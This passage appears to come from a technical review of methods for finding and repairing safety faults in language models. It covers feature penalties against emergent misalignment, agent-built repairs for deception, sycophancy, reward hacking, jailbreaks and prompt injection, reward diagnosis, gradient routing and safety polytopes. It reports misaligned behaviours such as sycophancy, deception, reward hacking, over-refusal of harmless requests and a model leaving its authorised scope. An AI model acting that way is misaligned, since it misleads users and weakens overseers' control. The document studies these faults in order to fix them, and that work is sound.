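If a few features carry the fault from one subject to another, an engineer might let a model learn the narrow task and block only the spread. Ustaomeroglu and Qu designed their method, BLOCK-EM, to do this. They start with two copies of a model, the original and one that narrow training has already made misbehave. They use a sparse autoencoder to get the features for layer 20, and even the smallest one they used has more than 60,000. They then select 20 of these features in three steps.

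1. They run both copies on 44 prompts and note which features became much more active, or much less active, after the narrow training.
2. They strengthen or weaken each of these features in both copies. They keep a feature if pushing it one way makes the original model misbehave and pushing it the other way makes the misaligned model behave better.
3. They vary the strength of the push and rank the features by the largest effect each can produce before too many replies become incoherent.

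They then train the original model again and add a penalty to the usual training loss:

total loss = task loss + λ · Σ max(0, zk − zk,0)²

Here zk is the activity of feature k in the model during training, zk,0 is its activity in the original model on the same text, and λ is the strength of the penalty. The subtraction is reversed for features that become less active in the misaligned copy. Suppose a harmful feature has an activity of 1.0 in the original model. Raising it to 1.5 during training adds 0.25 to the sum, while lowering it to 0.8 adds nothing, so the model can change freely in every direction except the one linked to misbehaviour.

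With λ at 1,000, misbehaviour on the general prompts fell from 40% to 21%, and almost all the replies stayed coherent. At 100,000, it fell to 2.8%, but 12% of the replies were incoherent. Ustaomeroglu and Qu got a better result by also freezing the layers after the twentieth, so that they couldn't adapt to get around the penalty. Misbehaviour then fell from 38% to 3%, while incoherence stayed near its original level.

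The 20 features found with financial data also worked for other training data. Using them reduced misbehaviour by an average of 93% across six domains. Incoherent replies rose by 2.72 percentage points, and performance on the narrow task fell by about 4%. The narrow task was itself to give bad advice, so the method separated two very similar behaviours. The model still gave harmful answers about money, as trained, but rarely misbehaved elsewhere.

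Choosing the right features mattered. Penalising random features didn't reduce misbehaviour, and choosing features only because their activity had changed worked less well than the full procedure. Hase and colleagues, by contrast, found that they could edit facts in almost any layer. But the two tests aren't equivalent, because an edit overwrites one answer, which is possible in many layers, whereas a penalty has to block whatever route training would otherwise take.

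### Why the misbehaviour came back

Ustaomeroglu and Qu considered three explanations for why the misbehaviour returned when training went beyond one pass through the data, even under a strong penalty.

The misbehaviour might have returned because the features changed their meaning during training, so the penalty no longer suppressed the right thing. The autoencoder still reconstructed the activations well, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. Alternatively, the layers after the twentieth, which the penalty doesn't reach, might have learned to bring the misbehaviour back, but it also returned when those layers were frozen.

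The remaining explanation is that training changed the model to use other features, in or before layer 20, that had the same effect. To test this, the researchers replaced the misaligned model's layer 20 activations with the original model's while the misaligned model was writing. The misbehaviour disappeared, so its cause was already present at that layer. A new search at layer 20 found more features that could control the misbehaviour. Blocking the new features together with the old ones kept misbehaviour lower during long training.

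BLOCK-EM therefore found an important route for the fault, but not every route. Its method prevents the fault during training and doesn't repair a finished model. The engineer also needs a misaligned copy to begin the search. A company that discovers a leak in its assistant after release would have such a copy, but would have to repeat the training with the penalty in place.

### One fault and one handle

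A shared feature can both spread a fault and help correct it, as a calculation shows. Suppose a model's tendency to misbehave in each field is the sum of a shared part, s, and a part specific to that field, so that its tendency in finance is s + f. All parts start at 0, and training on bad financial advice raises s + f to 2.

The shortest change that does this raises s and f by 1 each. This also raises the tendency in every other field to 1, although no training example mentioned those fields. An engineer who finds s can return the other fields to 0 by lowering it by 1. Finance falls only to 1, because half of that fault is stored in f. If she instead holds s at 0 during training, f has to rise to 2. The model then learns the bad financial advice while the other fields stay at 0, much as in the experiment with the 20 features.

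Suppose a second shared feature, t, counts a fifth as much as s, so that finance scores s + 0.2t + f. With s held at 0, the shortest change that brings finance to 2 raises t by about 0.38 and f by about 1.92. Every other field rises by 0.08, which a test could easily miss. If training pushes ten times as hard, the other fields rise by 0.77. A weak shared feature that hardly matters at first can therefore bring the misbehaviour back later.

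Sharing can therefore make a fault harder to find in the training data, but may make it easier to find in the activations. Suppose the insurance company trains its assistant on careless claims notes and the assistant starts to leak addresses. An engineer who looks through the training examples about privacy will find nothing wrong, because the cause is in data about something else. Searching the activations may be easier, since a few features could account for leaks, false statements and unauthorised changes. If each constraint were stored separately, the careless notes might never have affected privacy, but she would have to find and correct every other fault individually.

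This advantage holds only if the shared feature mostly produces faults. If the assistant also needs the feature for legitimate work, such as recognising a fraudster's tactics, suppressing it would impair that work. Ustaomeroglu and Qu's results on coherence and the narrow task are encouraging, but they provide little evidence about an assistant that has to follow dozens of constraints.

### The experiment nobody has published

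No one appears to have published an experiment that trains different numbers of constraints into copies of one model and measures how hard each constraint is to locate or repair. Such an experiment would directly test whether compressing many constraints into one policy makes violations harder to fix.

Each existing study covers part of this question. Wybitul and colleagues varied how much a model's subjects overlap, using bodies of knowledge rather than safety constraints. Siu and colleagues measured many behaviours in finished models, whose developers had already chosen the constraints. Li and Kasneci separated a harmful effect from a useful one, but the harm came from a vector they had added themselves. Ustaomeroglu and Qu followed a fault from its source in the training data, but did not vary how many constraints the model had learned before the fault appeared.

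Researchers could test this directly by training copies of one model on 1, 4, 16 and 64 constraints, always including privacy, and planting the same privacy fault in each copy. Every copy would need the same number of privacy examples and the same total amount of training, with neutral text replacing examples of the missing constraints. Otherwise, a repair might become harder only because the model was trained for longer or because privacy made up a smaller share of its training. The constraints would also have to be ones that don't contradict each other.

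If compression is the problem, finding and repairing the privacy fault should take more effort and cause more collateral damage as the number of constraints grows. If constraints mostly occupy nearly perpendicular directions, effort and damage should stay about the same until the model has little room for more. If constraints share a few general features, repair might get easier as their number grows, because training on the other constraints would strengthen the features that a correction can use.

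## Repairing a violation by further training

Developers have to repair their models before anyone runs such an experiment. The most direct repair is to train a model on examples of what it should have done, as AI agents did for ten kinds of failure in Chen, Wen and Kirchner's study.

### Ten failures, one at a time

The ten failures were sycophancy, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violations, power-seeking, concealing uncertainty, exploiting a flawed measure of success (reward hacking), complying with disguised harmful requests (jailbreaks), and obeying instructions hidden in a document or a tool's output (prompt injection). For each, the researchers chose an open model with roughly 2 to 7 billion weights and plenty of room to improve.

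The agents, built on Claude Opus 4.8, then looked for repairs. Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent would read earlier research, write a training program, run it for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor and receive a score. It could see the other agents' attempts. The agents could not train on benchmark questions or copy a stronger model's answers, so 74% of their methods took training examples from the faulty model's own output.

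On each benchmark, the evaluator calculated how much of the gap between the original score and a perfect score the repair had closed:

gap closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

It then took the geometric mean over the three to five benchmarks for that failure. If a repair closes 80%, 40% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks, its score is the cube root of 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.1, or about 32%. The ordinary average would be 43%. A repair that leaves one benchmark unchanged scores zero, so an agent can't succeed by working on the easiest benchmark alone.

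The agents needed several benchmarks. When the researchers gave them only one, the best method for prompt injection closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two related benchmarks, it closed one gap by 2.0% and widened the other by 11.9%.

With the full set of benchmarks, the top-scoring repair for every failure also improved on the original model in a test the agents had never seen. The tests differed in how new they were. The unseen privacy questions covered a European data protection law, but they came from a collection whose other questions the agents had already optimised for. The unseen prompt injection test was more demanding because it required the model to use tools.

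The researchers also used Petri, an auditing program in which one language model invents situations, converses with the model under test and rates that model's worst behaviour from 1 to 10, where 10 is worst. The repaired models scored better than the originals on almost every failure and conversation length. The same methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

Benchmark scores only roughly predicted the results of these audits. The original model was rated 7.5 for deception. The top-ranked repair lowered that rating to 5.7, and a mid-ranked repair lowered it to 5.4. A repair near the bottom of the rankings raised it to 8.1, although its benchmark score was slightly positive. An engineer who accepted any improvement on the benchmark could therefore have made the model more deceptive.

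The researchers estimated that the language model cost about $4 an hour per agent, so a search by five agents over 48 hours would cost just under $1,000, plus the computing time for training and evaluation. The best methods beat the best ideas from 28 human safety researchers on all seven failures that the humans worked on, though the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score.

### What the agents knew about the inside of the model

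Some agents used internal information even though they didn't have to locate a fault. About a quarter of the 1,601 methods involved steering. On jailbreaks, agents combined ordinary safety training with changes to a direction that earlier research had linked to refusal.

Internal information seems to have mattered for sycophancy. Chen, Wen and Kirchner repeated that search three times with tighter limits on what the agents could do. The table shows the largest score in each full run.

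| What the agents could use | Gap closed (%) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training on example replies, public data only | 6.0 |
| Ordinary training on example replies, any permitted data | 4.5 |
| The same, plus training to match a frozen copy of the model | 18.7 |
| Any permitted method | 26.4 |

In the unrestricted run, 74% of the methods used steering. The winning method steered a copy of the model away from a sycophantic direction, then trained the original model to give the copy's answers. This turned a temporary change in activations into a lasting change in the weights. The agents needed to find a direction that affected sycophancy, but not the weights responsible for it. Each row describes a single run on one small model, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

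Training on matched pairs of examples can limit the side effects of a repair. The best repair for deception taught a model to continue a passage that gave the right capital of a country and to correct one that gave the wrong capital. The two versions were otherwise identical. Without the true passages, the model might have learned to contradict everything it was given. An engineer could do the same for the insurance assistant by pairing a stranger's request for an address with the customer's own request for it. More than half of all the agents' methods used matched pairs of some kind.

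This repair also trained only the attention parts of the network, because earlier studies had located factual knowledge mainly in the MLPs. It closed 82% of the gap, but the result doesn't show how much of that improvement came from the choice of weights.

### Damage within the permitted margin

The evaluator rejected a repair for harming other abilities only if the 95% confidence intervals for the repaired and original models' scores didn't overlap. With 200 test prompts for instruction-following, a repair could lower the score by roughly 11 to 13 percentage points and still pass.

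Instruction-following got worse after all ten reported repairs. It fell by 9.5 to 12 points in the repairs for privacy, deception, hallucination, jailbreaks and prompt injection. Each drop on its own could be due to chance, but ten drops out of ten would be unlikely if the repairs had no effect. General knowledge stayed level or improved in eight cases. The repair for reward hacking lowered the mathematics score by 10 points.

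These repairs therefore pass the third test, that other behaviour stays acceptable, only if a company can accept an assistant that follows instructions less reliably. A repaired insurance assistant might keep addresses private but more often change the wrong field in a claim file. The evaluator also didn't check whether repairing one failure had worsened the other nine, a side effect that critics of shared weights would expect.

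### Repairing all ten together

Chen, Wen and Kirchner warn that mitigating one failure can worsen another, and cite evidence that training a model to answer consistently may reinforce its existing bad tendencies. In a later experiment, they therefore asked an agent built on Claude Sonnet 5 to repair all ten failures together in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. This version had received some initial training on relevant examples, but not most of Anthropic's usual alignment training.

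The agent could write new training data but not change the training method. The evaluator audited each attempt with Petri and rejected it if any of the ten failures became significantly worse. It also rejected models that refused more harmless requests or more often recognised that they were being tested.

In about 60 hours, the agent tried more than 50 solutions. The best one brought the model's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the released Claude Opus 4.8, which had received Anthropic's full training. That solution used around 2,400 examples, built from simple templates and public datasets. Training for the open model Tülu 3 used roughly 300,000 preference pairs.

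The two scores are less comparable than they look. The agent optimised for this audit and the researchers reported its best attempt, which tends to favour the 65% figure, while Anthropic's training had to cover much more than these ten failures. The result shows that a small amount of data can repair several measured faults together in a large model, but it gives little evidence about how the model behaves elsewhere.

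An appendix describes two similar week-long searches on open models, GLM-4-32B and Qwen2.5-72B, and counts the side effects. The ten failures there were slightly different and included child safety, self-harm and emotional reliance. Claude Opus 4.8 agents did the repairs, and the score combined breadth with depth:

score = (number of failures improved / 10) × geometric mean of the gaps closed on those failures

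A repair that closes half the gap on two failures and improves nothing else scores 0.2 × 50%, or 10%.

| Outcome | GLM-4-32B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Repairs scored | 340 | 227 |
| Repairs rejected for any side effect | 73 | 90 |
| Rejected at least partly for refusing harmless requests | 69 | 84 |
| Rejected at least partly for significantly worsening one of the ten failures | 2 | 0 |
| Repairs that improved all ten | 116 | 141 |

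Repairing one of the ten failures worsened the others much less than the critics' argument implies. Small losses were common. For example, 135 of the repairs to GLM-4-32B made it somewhat more willing to give dangerous help. But the losses were almost never significant, and many repairs improved everything.

The repairs conflicted mainly with helpfulness. The best accepted repair to GLM-4-32B scored 21.6%, while the highest-scoring rejected one scored 48.0%. The rejected model closed 64.5% of the gap on sycophancy, compared with 16.7% for the accepted one, and did better on every other failure except child safety. But it refused too many harmless requests, much as the customer was refused after the change (2, 0) in the worked example.

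This is evidence against the view that repairing one constraint in shared weights must weaken others. It doesn't show that sharing weights is harmless, because the agents worked on all ten failures at once and the evaluator would have rejected a serious loss on any of them. An engineer who repairs only privacy and doesn't measure honesty could make honesty much worse without noticing.

The researchers also acknowledge that they didn't test whether the repairs survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, so we don't know whether the method passes the fourth test. The method works only on failures that someone has learned to measure, and failures that appear only after days of autonomous work would be slow to measure.

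### When extra examples don't protect other behaviour

An engineer can try to protect good behaviour by adding examples of it to the training data. Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues found in *Selective Generalization* that this may not be enough. They studied prevention during training, not repair afterwards, but an engineer who retrains a model to fix one fault must also avoid causing others.

In one experiment, researchers trained Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice and tried to prevent the bad behaviour from spreading beyond medicine, which is known as emergent misalignment. Adding about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless replies didn't stop the spread, and slightly reduced good behaviour on general questions. Giving those examples more weight helped, but the model then learned the medical task less well.

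Penalizing changes in the model's predictions worked better. While the model learned the medical task, the penalty grew as its predictions on the good examples moved away from the original model's, as measured by KL divergence, which compares two sets of probabilities. Ordinary training rewards the model for reproducing one given reply, whereas the penalty also takes into account the probabilities the model gives to other words. The trade-off between the task and general behaviour shrank but didn't disappear.

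In the second experiment, Azarbal and colleagues trained a small Gemma model to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. In some examples, users proposed an answer and asked the model to confirm it, and every proposed answer was correct. The model got better at mathematics but also became more likely to confirm wrong answers, even on questions about capital cities and medicine.

To prevent this, the researchers added examples in which an assistant corrected mistakes about capital cities. Several methods used these examples effectively, and the best result came from removing the part of each mathematics update that pointed along the gradient for the added examples, but results varied widely between runs. In further tests, only corrections about common divisors prevented sycophancy on questions about common divisors, so the added examples had to resemble the behaviour they were meant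 to protect.

In a simpler experiment, Azarbal and colleagues taught a model to choose a colour from a point's position and an accompanying word, then reversed the colours only for words about positive emotions. The model learned the change but got every other category of word wrong. Adding one word from another category to the training mostly corrected that word alone, while adding five often corrected other categories too. Words about negative emotions were the hardest to restore, perhaps because the model represents them much like words about positive emotions, but the researchers didn't measure those representations.

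A few general examples of honesty might not protect the insurance assistant's honesty during a privacy repair. The engineer would do better to penalise changes on examples close to the cases she wants to preserve. In Chen, Wen and Kirchner's study, 63% of the agents' methods included a similar precaution, either such a penalty or a sample of ordinary training data.

### One form of a fault for another

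A repair can also stop the measured form of a violation while another form persists or grows. *Beacon* (Pandey, Puniya and colleagues, 2026) tested this for sycophancy by changing instructions and activations, without further training. The models had to choose between a well-reasoned reply and a flattering one. The researchers sorted the wrong choices into four kinds, including emotional framing, where the model chooses reassurance over analysis, and hedged sycophancy, where it avoids disagreement through vague wording.

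They then wrote a separate instruction for each model, aimed at its most common errors. This mostly made things worse. Gemma 2 27B's accuracy fell from 93% to 61%, and Llama 3.1 8B's fell from 88% to 79%. Llama's instruction targeted emotional framing, its most common error, but the percentages imply that the number of these errors rose from about 5 to 11.

There is less evidence that one form replaced another. On 75 test questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from five errors to six. Its hedged errors rose from two to four, while its single case of emotional framing disappeared. GPT-4o's entire shift was one error.

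Steering produced a clearer shift. When Pandey and colleagues steered Qwen 2.5 7B towards correct choices on 45 questions, accuracy rose from about 67% to 76%. Emotional framing errors fell from seven to two, but errors of hedged sycophancy, which is less obvious, rose from four to seven. The model was less sycophantic overall, but a larger share of its remaining sycophancy was hedged. The numbers are still small, and the model classified its own errors.

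### Finding the cause in the training

An engineer can also look for the reward or data that caused the fault, as OpenAI did when GPT-4o became sycophantic. In April 2025, OpenAI first said it had relied too heavily on short-term feedback. In a fuller account in May, it attributed the fault to a combination of changes. It added that users' ratings can favour agreeable replies and that the model's memory of a user had made sycophancy worse in some cases.

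Before release, the new model did well on standard evaluations and in a trial with a small number of users, who seemed to like it. But if users like flattery, it will show up as an improvement in a trial that measures what they like. OpenAI gave the evaluation and trial results more weight than its testers' unease.

This diagnosis may also explain why OpenAI withdrew the whole update. Each change might have contributed, so there was no single faulty part to remove. The changes had also all gone into one trained model, so leaving one out would have meant training and testing another version while people kept using the faulty one. Restoring the old weights was faster. Combining the changes therefore made a narrow repair harder, but the difficulty came at least partly from the combined rewards and the lack of a test, regardless of how the weights were laid out.

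More recently, Reuters (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope, a requirement that is also one of the insurance assistant's four constraints. OpenAI does not appear to have explained what caused the fault, whether it tried to train the fault away, or why a repair couldn't be ready in time, so the case is not evidence for or against the idea that shared weights delay repairs.

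The method in *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* may help developers who don't know what a reward encourages. Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin tested it on a reward model that was supposed to encourage helpfulness, and it found an undesirable objective in 58.8% of 34 independent trials. Asking a language model to describe the changes in a sample of replies never found one. Using a fixed list of 15 possible objectives found one in 44.1% of trials, but someone had to write the list first.

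In one trial, the method gave a weight of 0.35 to clearer and more specific advice, 0.27 to longer replies and only 0.08 to greater permissiveness about illegal or unethical acts. A fault can therefore be a small part of a reward that mostly favours what the developer wants. The method found seriously misaligned behaviour in three of four trials when it used copies of the model saved throughout training, but in only one of four when it used just the first and last versions.

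The method still missed the problem in about four trials out of ten, and another language model labelled which objectives were undesirable. The method also needs an explicit reward and a series of saved models. A developer who had both could use the result to decide which reward to change, but would then have to retrain the model.

### A broken rule in the sub-scores

Diagnosis is easier when the developer records each part of the reward separately. Tam, Lin and colleagues (2026) give an unusually detailed example in *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents*. They trained a model with 4 billion weights to write small programs for language models to use. Each program came with a description of how other models should call it. The program had to contain the function named in the description, with matching parameters.

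An early version of the training went wrong at the sixth step.

| Training step | Overall reward | Missing function name (%) | Mismatched parameters (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.043 | 5.2 | 3.6 |
| 5 | 2.123 | 0.0 | 2.6 |
| 6 | 1.641 | 13.5 | 10.4 |
| 7 | 1.402 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The overall reward showed that something was wrong, but not what. The separate scores pointed to the naming and parameter rules. Another obvious possible cause was that the researchers had just replaced the model that tested the programs with a newer copy. This was not the main cause, because programs that followed the rules still answered 5.26 of 8 test questions on average, almost as many as the 5.44 before.

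Tam and colleagues traced the fault to two parts of the reward that treated the same mistake differently. A rule-checking program gave zero for a missing function name, while a language model judge only halved its score. A broken program that received 0.4 from the judge would still get 0.2 after weighting. They changed the judge's score to zero in such cases and added the naming rule to the judge's instructions.

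Their explanation of the cause is less certain than their diagnosis of which rule broke. They also write that, during training, scoring of a broken program stopped before the judge saw it, in which case the judge could not have rewarded the program directly. The judge may instead have encouraged a style with many helper functions, which later led to naming mistakes. Their account of the failure doesn't compare training with and without the correction.

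The separate scores that Tam and colleagues recommend as an early warning gave no warning in this case. Missing names increased at the same step that the overall reward fell, and both measures had looked normal one step earlier. The separate scores helped narrow the search once the fault had appeared, even though all the rules were trained into the same weights.

A program can check exactly whether a function name matches, but whether the insurance assistant should disclose an address depends on who is asking and why. A separate privacy score would therefore have to rely on the judgement of a person or another model. That score could have the same kind of fault as the judge in this experiment, and the engineer would then have to fix the score before using it to repair the assistant.

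## Training or storing constraints separately

Developers can also prepare for repairs by keeping a constraint separate. They can reserve part of the network's weights for it, add a small component for it to a finished network, or move it into a module outside the network. If the separation holds, any of these should help an engineer find the fault faster and fix it with less risk to other behaviour.

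### Reserving part of the weights

*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler et al., 2024) multiplies each example's gradient by a mask as it passes back through the network. A mask value of 1 lets the example update that part of the network as usual, and a value of 0 blocks the update. The network still processes every example with all its weights, so the mask affects only which parts learn from it.

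Cloud and colleagues first tried this on a network that compresses a picture of a handwritten digit into 32 numbers and then redraws it. They routed digits 0 to 4 to the first 16 numbers and digits 5 to 9 to the second 16. To check the separation, they trained another decoder to redraw every digit from the second 16 alone. It could redraw 5 to 9, but it drew nearly the same image for every digit from 0 to 4. Without routing, a network trained on one group of digits also encodes enough to redraw the other.

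They then trained a small language model on children's stories and removed one subject, forests and trees. During training, they routed stories about that subject to added neurons, which they later deleted. The deletion slightly damaged the rest of the model, so they followed it with a few steps of ordinary training. When only some of the forest stories were labelled, this worked better than every rival method, including leaving the labelled stories out of the training data.

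One routing experiment separated behaviours instead of knowledge. An agent in a simple grid world learned to visit two kinds of square, diamonds and ghosts, and routing placed each behaviour in a different module. Switching off the ghost module left an agent that headed for diamonds. This worked even when only 1% of the training data was labelled.

Shilov and colleagues developed the masking rule that Wybitul and colleagues later used in their six models. It masks the gradients of the weights, whereas Cloud and colleagues mask the gradients of activations in a few layers. Shilov and colleagues removed Spanish from a bilingual model with 64 million weights and, in another experiment, biology from a model with 254 million weights trained on Wikipedia. They compared the Wikipedia model with two models trained on filtered data. The weak filter left out biology articles, and the strict filter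 also left out medicine, chemistry and earth science.

After removal, the masked model had less knowledge of biology than either filtered model. Its loss on related subjects was between those of the two filtered models, so it had kept some knowledge that strict filtering would have removed. Masking made training modestly less efficient. An ordinary model could reach the same loss on general subjects with about 5% less computing, though the paper's introduction gives the slowdown as 6%. The slowdown was larger in the Spanish experiment with 1% of the Spanish text unlabelled, where the masked model finished about as good at English as a filtered model was after 80% of its training.

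Shilov and colleagues also trained each model on biology again, mixed with other text, to see how quickly it relearned the subject.

| How the model lost biology | Training steps to relearn it | Biology tokens needed |
|---|---|---|
| RMU, after ordinary training | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| Masking, then deletion | 350 | 92 million |

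Part of the masked model's resistance to relearning may come from its slightly weaker general ability. When the researchers compared it with filtered models whose training they had stopped early, at the same general loss, its relearning curve eventually met the weak-filter model's. It still resisted relearning far better than RMU, the unlearning method that did the least collateral damage in Wybitul and colleagues' experiment.

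These models are small, and they were evaluated on loss, not on whether they could complete a task. The experiments also tested deletion, which repairs a violation only if the deleted part contains the fault. If the insurance assistant stored its privacy constraint in a reserved part, deleting that part would make it leak more. The engineer would have to retrain that part while freezing the other weights. This could still change other behaviour, because the rest of the network uses the retrained part's output.

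### Absorption

Routing is useful mainly because labels are incomplete. A developer who could label every biology text could leave those texts out of training. Cloud and colleagues found that when they routed a narrow set of examples, the ability to handle a broader set also ended up in the assigned part of the model, an effect they call absorption.

A simplified layer shows how this can happen. Suppose labelled Spanish texts have already made the assigned part respond to Spanish with an activity of 3, while the rest of the layer responds with 1. The layer then trains on an unlabelled Spanish sentence, with no mask applied. A gradient step changes each output weight in proportion to the activity it multiplies, so the assigned part's weight changes three times as much. That change is then multiplied by an activity three times as large, which makes its effect on the output nine times as large.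 The assigned part therefore supplies nine-tenths of the improvement, even without a label.

To measure how much Spanish the rest of the model learned, Shilov and colleagues left 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled and deleted the part assigned to Spanish after training. The remaining model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 Spanish tokens. They call the ratio of 965,000 to 144 million leakage, here about 0.7%. If a developer filtered the data instead, leakage would be 100% by definition, because the model would learn normally from every text the filter missed. Leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled, and it fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights.

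The mechanism is only partly clear. Unlabelled Spanish text changed the assigned part much more than English text did, as absorption predicts. But the other weights received updates of similar size from both languages, which seems to conflict with the low leakage. Shilov and colleagues suggest that the direction of the updates matters as well as their size.

Absorption also means that the labels don't determine exactly what the assigned part learns. In a model with 303 million weights, Cloud and colleagues routed the word "California" to a single number in the activations. Raising that number made the model write about California. But the words most closely aligned with it also included Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, which they had never routed. A part reserved for privacy might likewise come to handle an unlabelled request from someone posing as a courier. It might also come to handle a customer's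 request for her own address, and retraining the part would then put her at risk again.

### Separate adapters for separate harms

Developers can also add the separation to a finished model. Campbell, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *An Efficient and Modular Framework for Targeted Harm Mitigation in LLMs*, leave the original weights unchanged and train seven adapters, which are small sets of extra weights. An adapter changes a weight matrix W₀ to

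W = W₀ + AB

where A is a tall, narrow matrix and B a short, wide one. If W₀ has 4,096 rows and columns and the narrow side is 8, A and B together have 65,536 weights, about 0.4% of the 16.8 million in W₀.

The system works in three steps.

1. The original model writes a reply.
2. One adapter, the router, classifies the reply as harmless or as one of six kinds of harm: profanity, sexual content, social bias, unethical behaviour, violence, or a general category for anything else.
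3. If the reply is harmful, the adapter for that kind of harm rewrites it.

This separation is stricter than reserving part of the weights. The adapter for social bias runs only when the router selects it, so retraining it can't affect replies generated without it. But a correction to one adapter doesn't spread to the others.

Campbell and colleagues tested the system on three collections of harmful replies, using Granite models with 2 and 8 billion weights. The router scored above 80% on F1, which balances how often its choice of category is right against how many cases it catches. Another language model judged the rewriting by comparing each new reply with the original. The table shows how often a Llama model preferred the new reply on one collection, SafeRLHF, when the system used the smaller Granite model. In the first two columns of results, the system didn't have to choose an adapter.

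| Kind of harm | Original model asked to rewrite (%) | Specialised adapter (%) | Full system with router (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General harm | 100 | 99 | 99 |
| Profanity | 100 | 100 | 91 |
| Sexual content | 93 | 93 | 76 |
| Social bias | 100 | 100 | 94 |
| Unethical behaviour | 99 | 100 | 93 |
| Violence | 100 | 100 | 95 |

The specialised adapters did no better than the original model with a suitable instruction, as Campbell and colleagues acknowledge for the Granite models generally. The full system did slightly worse than either, probably because the router sometimes chose the wrong adapter, a kind of error that separating the constraints introduced. The test was also lenient, since a new reply only had to be better than one that was already harmful, and Campbell and colleagues note that the adapters may produce replies that no longer answer the question.

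The method adds moderate overhead at run time. Each reply needs a call to the router, and a harmful reply also needs a rewrite. These adapters take effect only after a trigger in the text, so they can reuse the original model's calculations instead of processing the whole conversation again before starting, as an ordinary adapter would. The delay before the first word therefore stays constant as the conversation grows.

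Campbell and colleagues say that a developer can add or remove an adapter with minor retraining of the router. They compare ways of training the whole system, but they don't plant a fault in one adapter and measure what it takes to repair it. The system also corrects only one kind of harm per reply. If a reply incites violence against a minority, the router selects either violence or social bias, whichever is more probable, even if the other is more serious.

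### Do the faces of a safety polytope have names?

Chen, As and Krause (2025), in *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, separate constraints geometrically. They treat the model's internal state at one layer as a point in space and learn a safe region around the acceptable points. The region is a polytope, a shape with flat faces, and the model's state f is inside if

φk · f ≤ ξk for every face k

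where φk gives the direction of the face and ξk its distance. Suppose a state has two numbers and the faces require each to be at most 1. The state (1.5, 0.5) breaks only the first requirement, and the smallest correction moves it to (1, 0.5). While the model writes, the method makes a similar correction whenever the state leaves the region. It searches for the correction with up to 100 small optimisation steps, which adds computing time.

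The method blocked many attacks designed to make a model comply with harmful requests. The average success rate across nine kinds of attack fell from 12.9% to 0.3% on Llama 2 7B, from 55.8% to 3.3% on Ministral 8B, and from 27.6% to 11.8% on Qwen2 1.5B. Scores on a general-knowledge test changed by no more than 0.1 points. One kind of attack still always succeeded on the Qwen model, and the Ministral model often wrote incoherent text under attack.

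A comparison with an ordinary neural classifier again shows that detecting unsafe states accurately does not ensure effective steering away from them. On Llama 2, the classifier recognised unsafe states more accurately than the polytope, 97.3% against 91.2%. But when the researchers steered the model with the classifier, one common attack still succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 0.4% when they steered with the polytope.

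If each face stood for one constraint, an engineer could repair a privacy leak by moving the privacy face inwards. The training doesn't ensure this correspondence, because the examples are labelled only safe or unsafe. Chen and colleagues therefore used texts from 14 categories of harm to measure how informative each face's response was about each category. They scaled the results so that the most informative face for each category scored 1.

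The published scores match faces to categories only loosely. Only ten faces rank first across the 14 categories, because four of them rank first for two each. Face 45 ranks first for one category and scores between 0.92 and 0.98 on three others, so moving it would probably affect all four. The scores also don't show how strong the matches are, because the scaling gives the best face a 1 even if it reveals very little.

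A single category can also spread over several faces. Within texts about child abuse, one face responded mainly to kidnapping, another to sexual content and a third to bullying. These differences are meaningful, but they don't follow the categories a developer would write down. The faces matched those categories even less well without an extra layer that encourages each input to activate few features, and one face then scored 0.93 or more on nine categories.

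Many of the faces hardly responded to anything in training. On Ministral, a polytope with one face classified 76.8% of the texts correctly, and using 40 faces raised this only to 82.5%. The method may therefore tell safe texts from unsafe ones mostly by features common to many kinds of harm, much like the shared features behind emergent misalignment.

### Rewards and reasons outside the policy

Malomgré and Simoens propose keeping the reward model separate from the policy so that engineers can edit and reuse it. The reward model scores how closely a situation resembles expert behaviour, and a second function turns the score into a reward. An engineer could adjust that function to change how certain scores are rewarded everywhere, or add a local patch for one kind of mistake. Before accepting either change, she would attack the new version to find new faults and run regression tests on behaviour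 known to be good. If the policy later misbehaves, she can check whether the reward model scored the behaviour highly. If so, the reward is wrong; otherwise, the policy learned the reward badly.

Their description of this design includes only a toy example, and their related tests, in a three-dimensional cube and a mock patient portal, didn't compare patching with retraining.

Jahn and colleagues separate the norms more completely. A moral module holds written rules and works out which types of action are permissible. A decision module, which can be an ordinary language model, chooses an action, and a guard blocks the action if its type isn't permitted. A human adviser can object to a decision by naming the action, the reason it was wrong and what the agent should have done. Two early implementations, one with reinforcement learning and one with a language model, show that such a system can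 run. Jahn and colleagues plan to measure how reliable the full design is and how much it slows or weakens the agent.

### When confidentiality conflicts with a duty to intervene

The main objection to all these designs is that separate constraints still have to produce one action. Jahn and colleagues illustrate this with a therapy assistant that starts with two rules, to protect private data and to follow the patient's stated wishes, with wishes taking priority. A patient then writes that he is going to the park and will hurt himself.

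| Situation | Rules that apply | Which comes first | What the assistant may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| First message | Protect his location | No conflict | Keep the location private |
| Same message, after the adviser adds a rule | Protect his location; report the risk | Reporting | Report the risk |
| He also asks the assistant not to intervene | Protect his location; report the risk; follow his wishes | Reporting and wishes both outrank privacy, but neither outranks the other | Report the risk or follow his wish |

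In the first situation, the assistant does nothing because it has no rule about reporting harm. The adviser objects and supplies one that takes priority over the privacy rule. This repair leaves the privacy rule itself unchanged.

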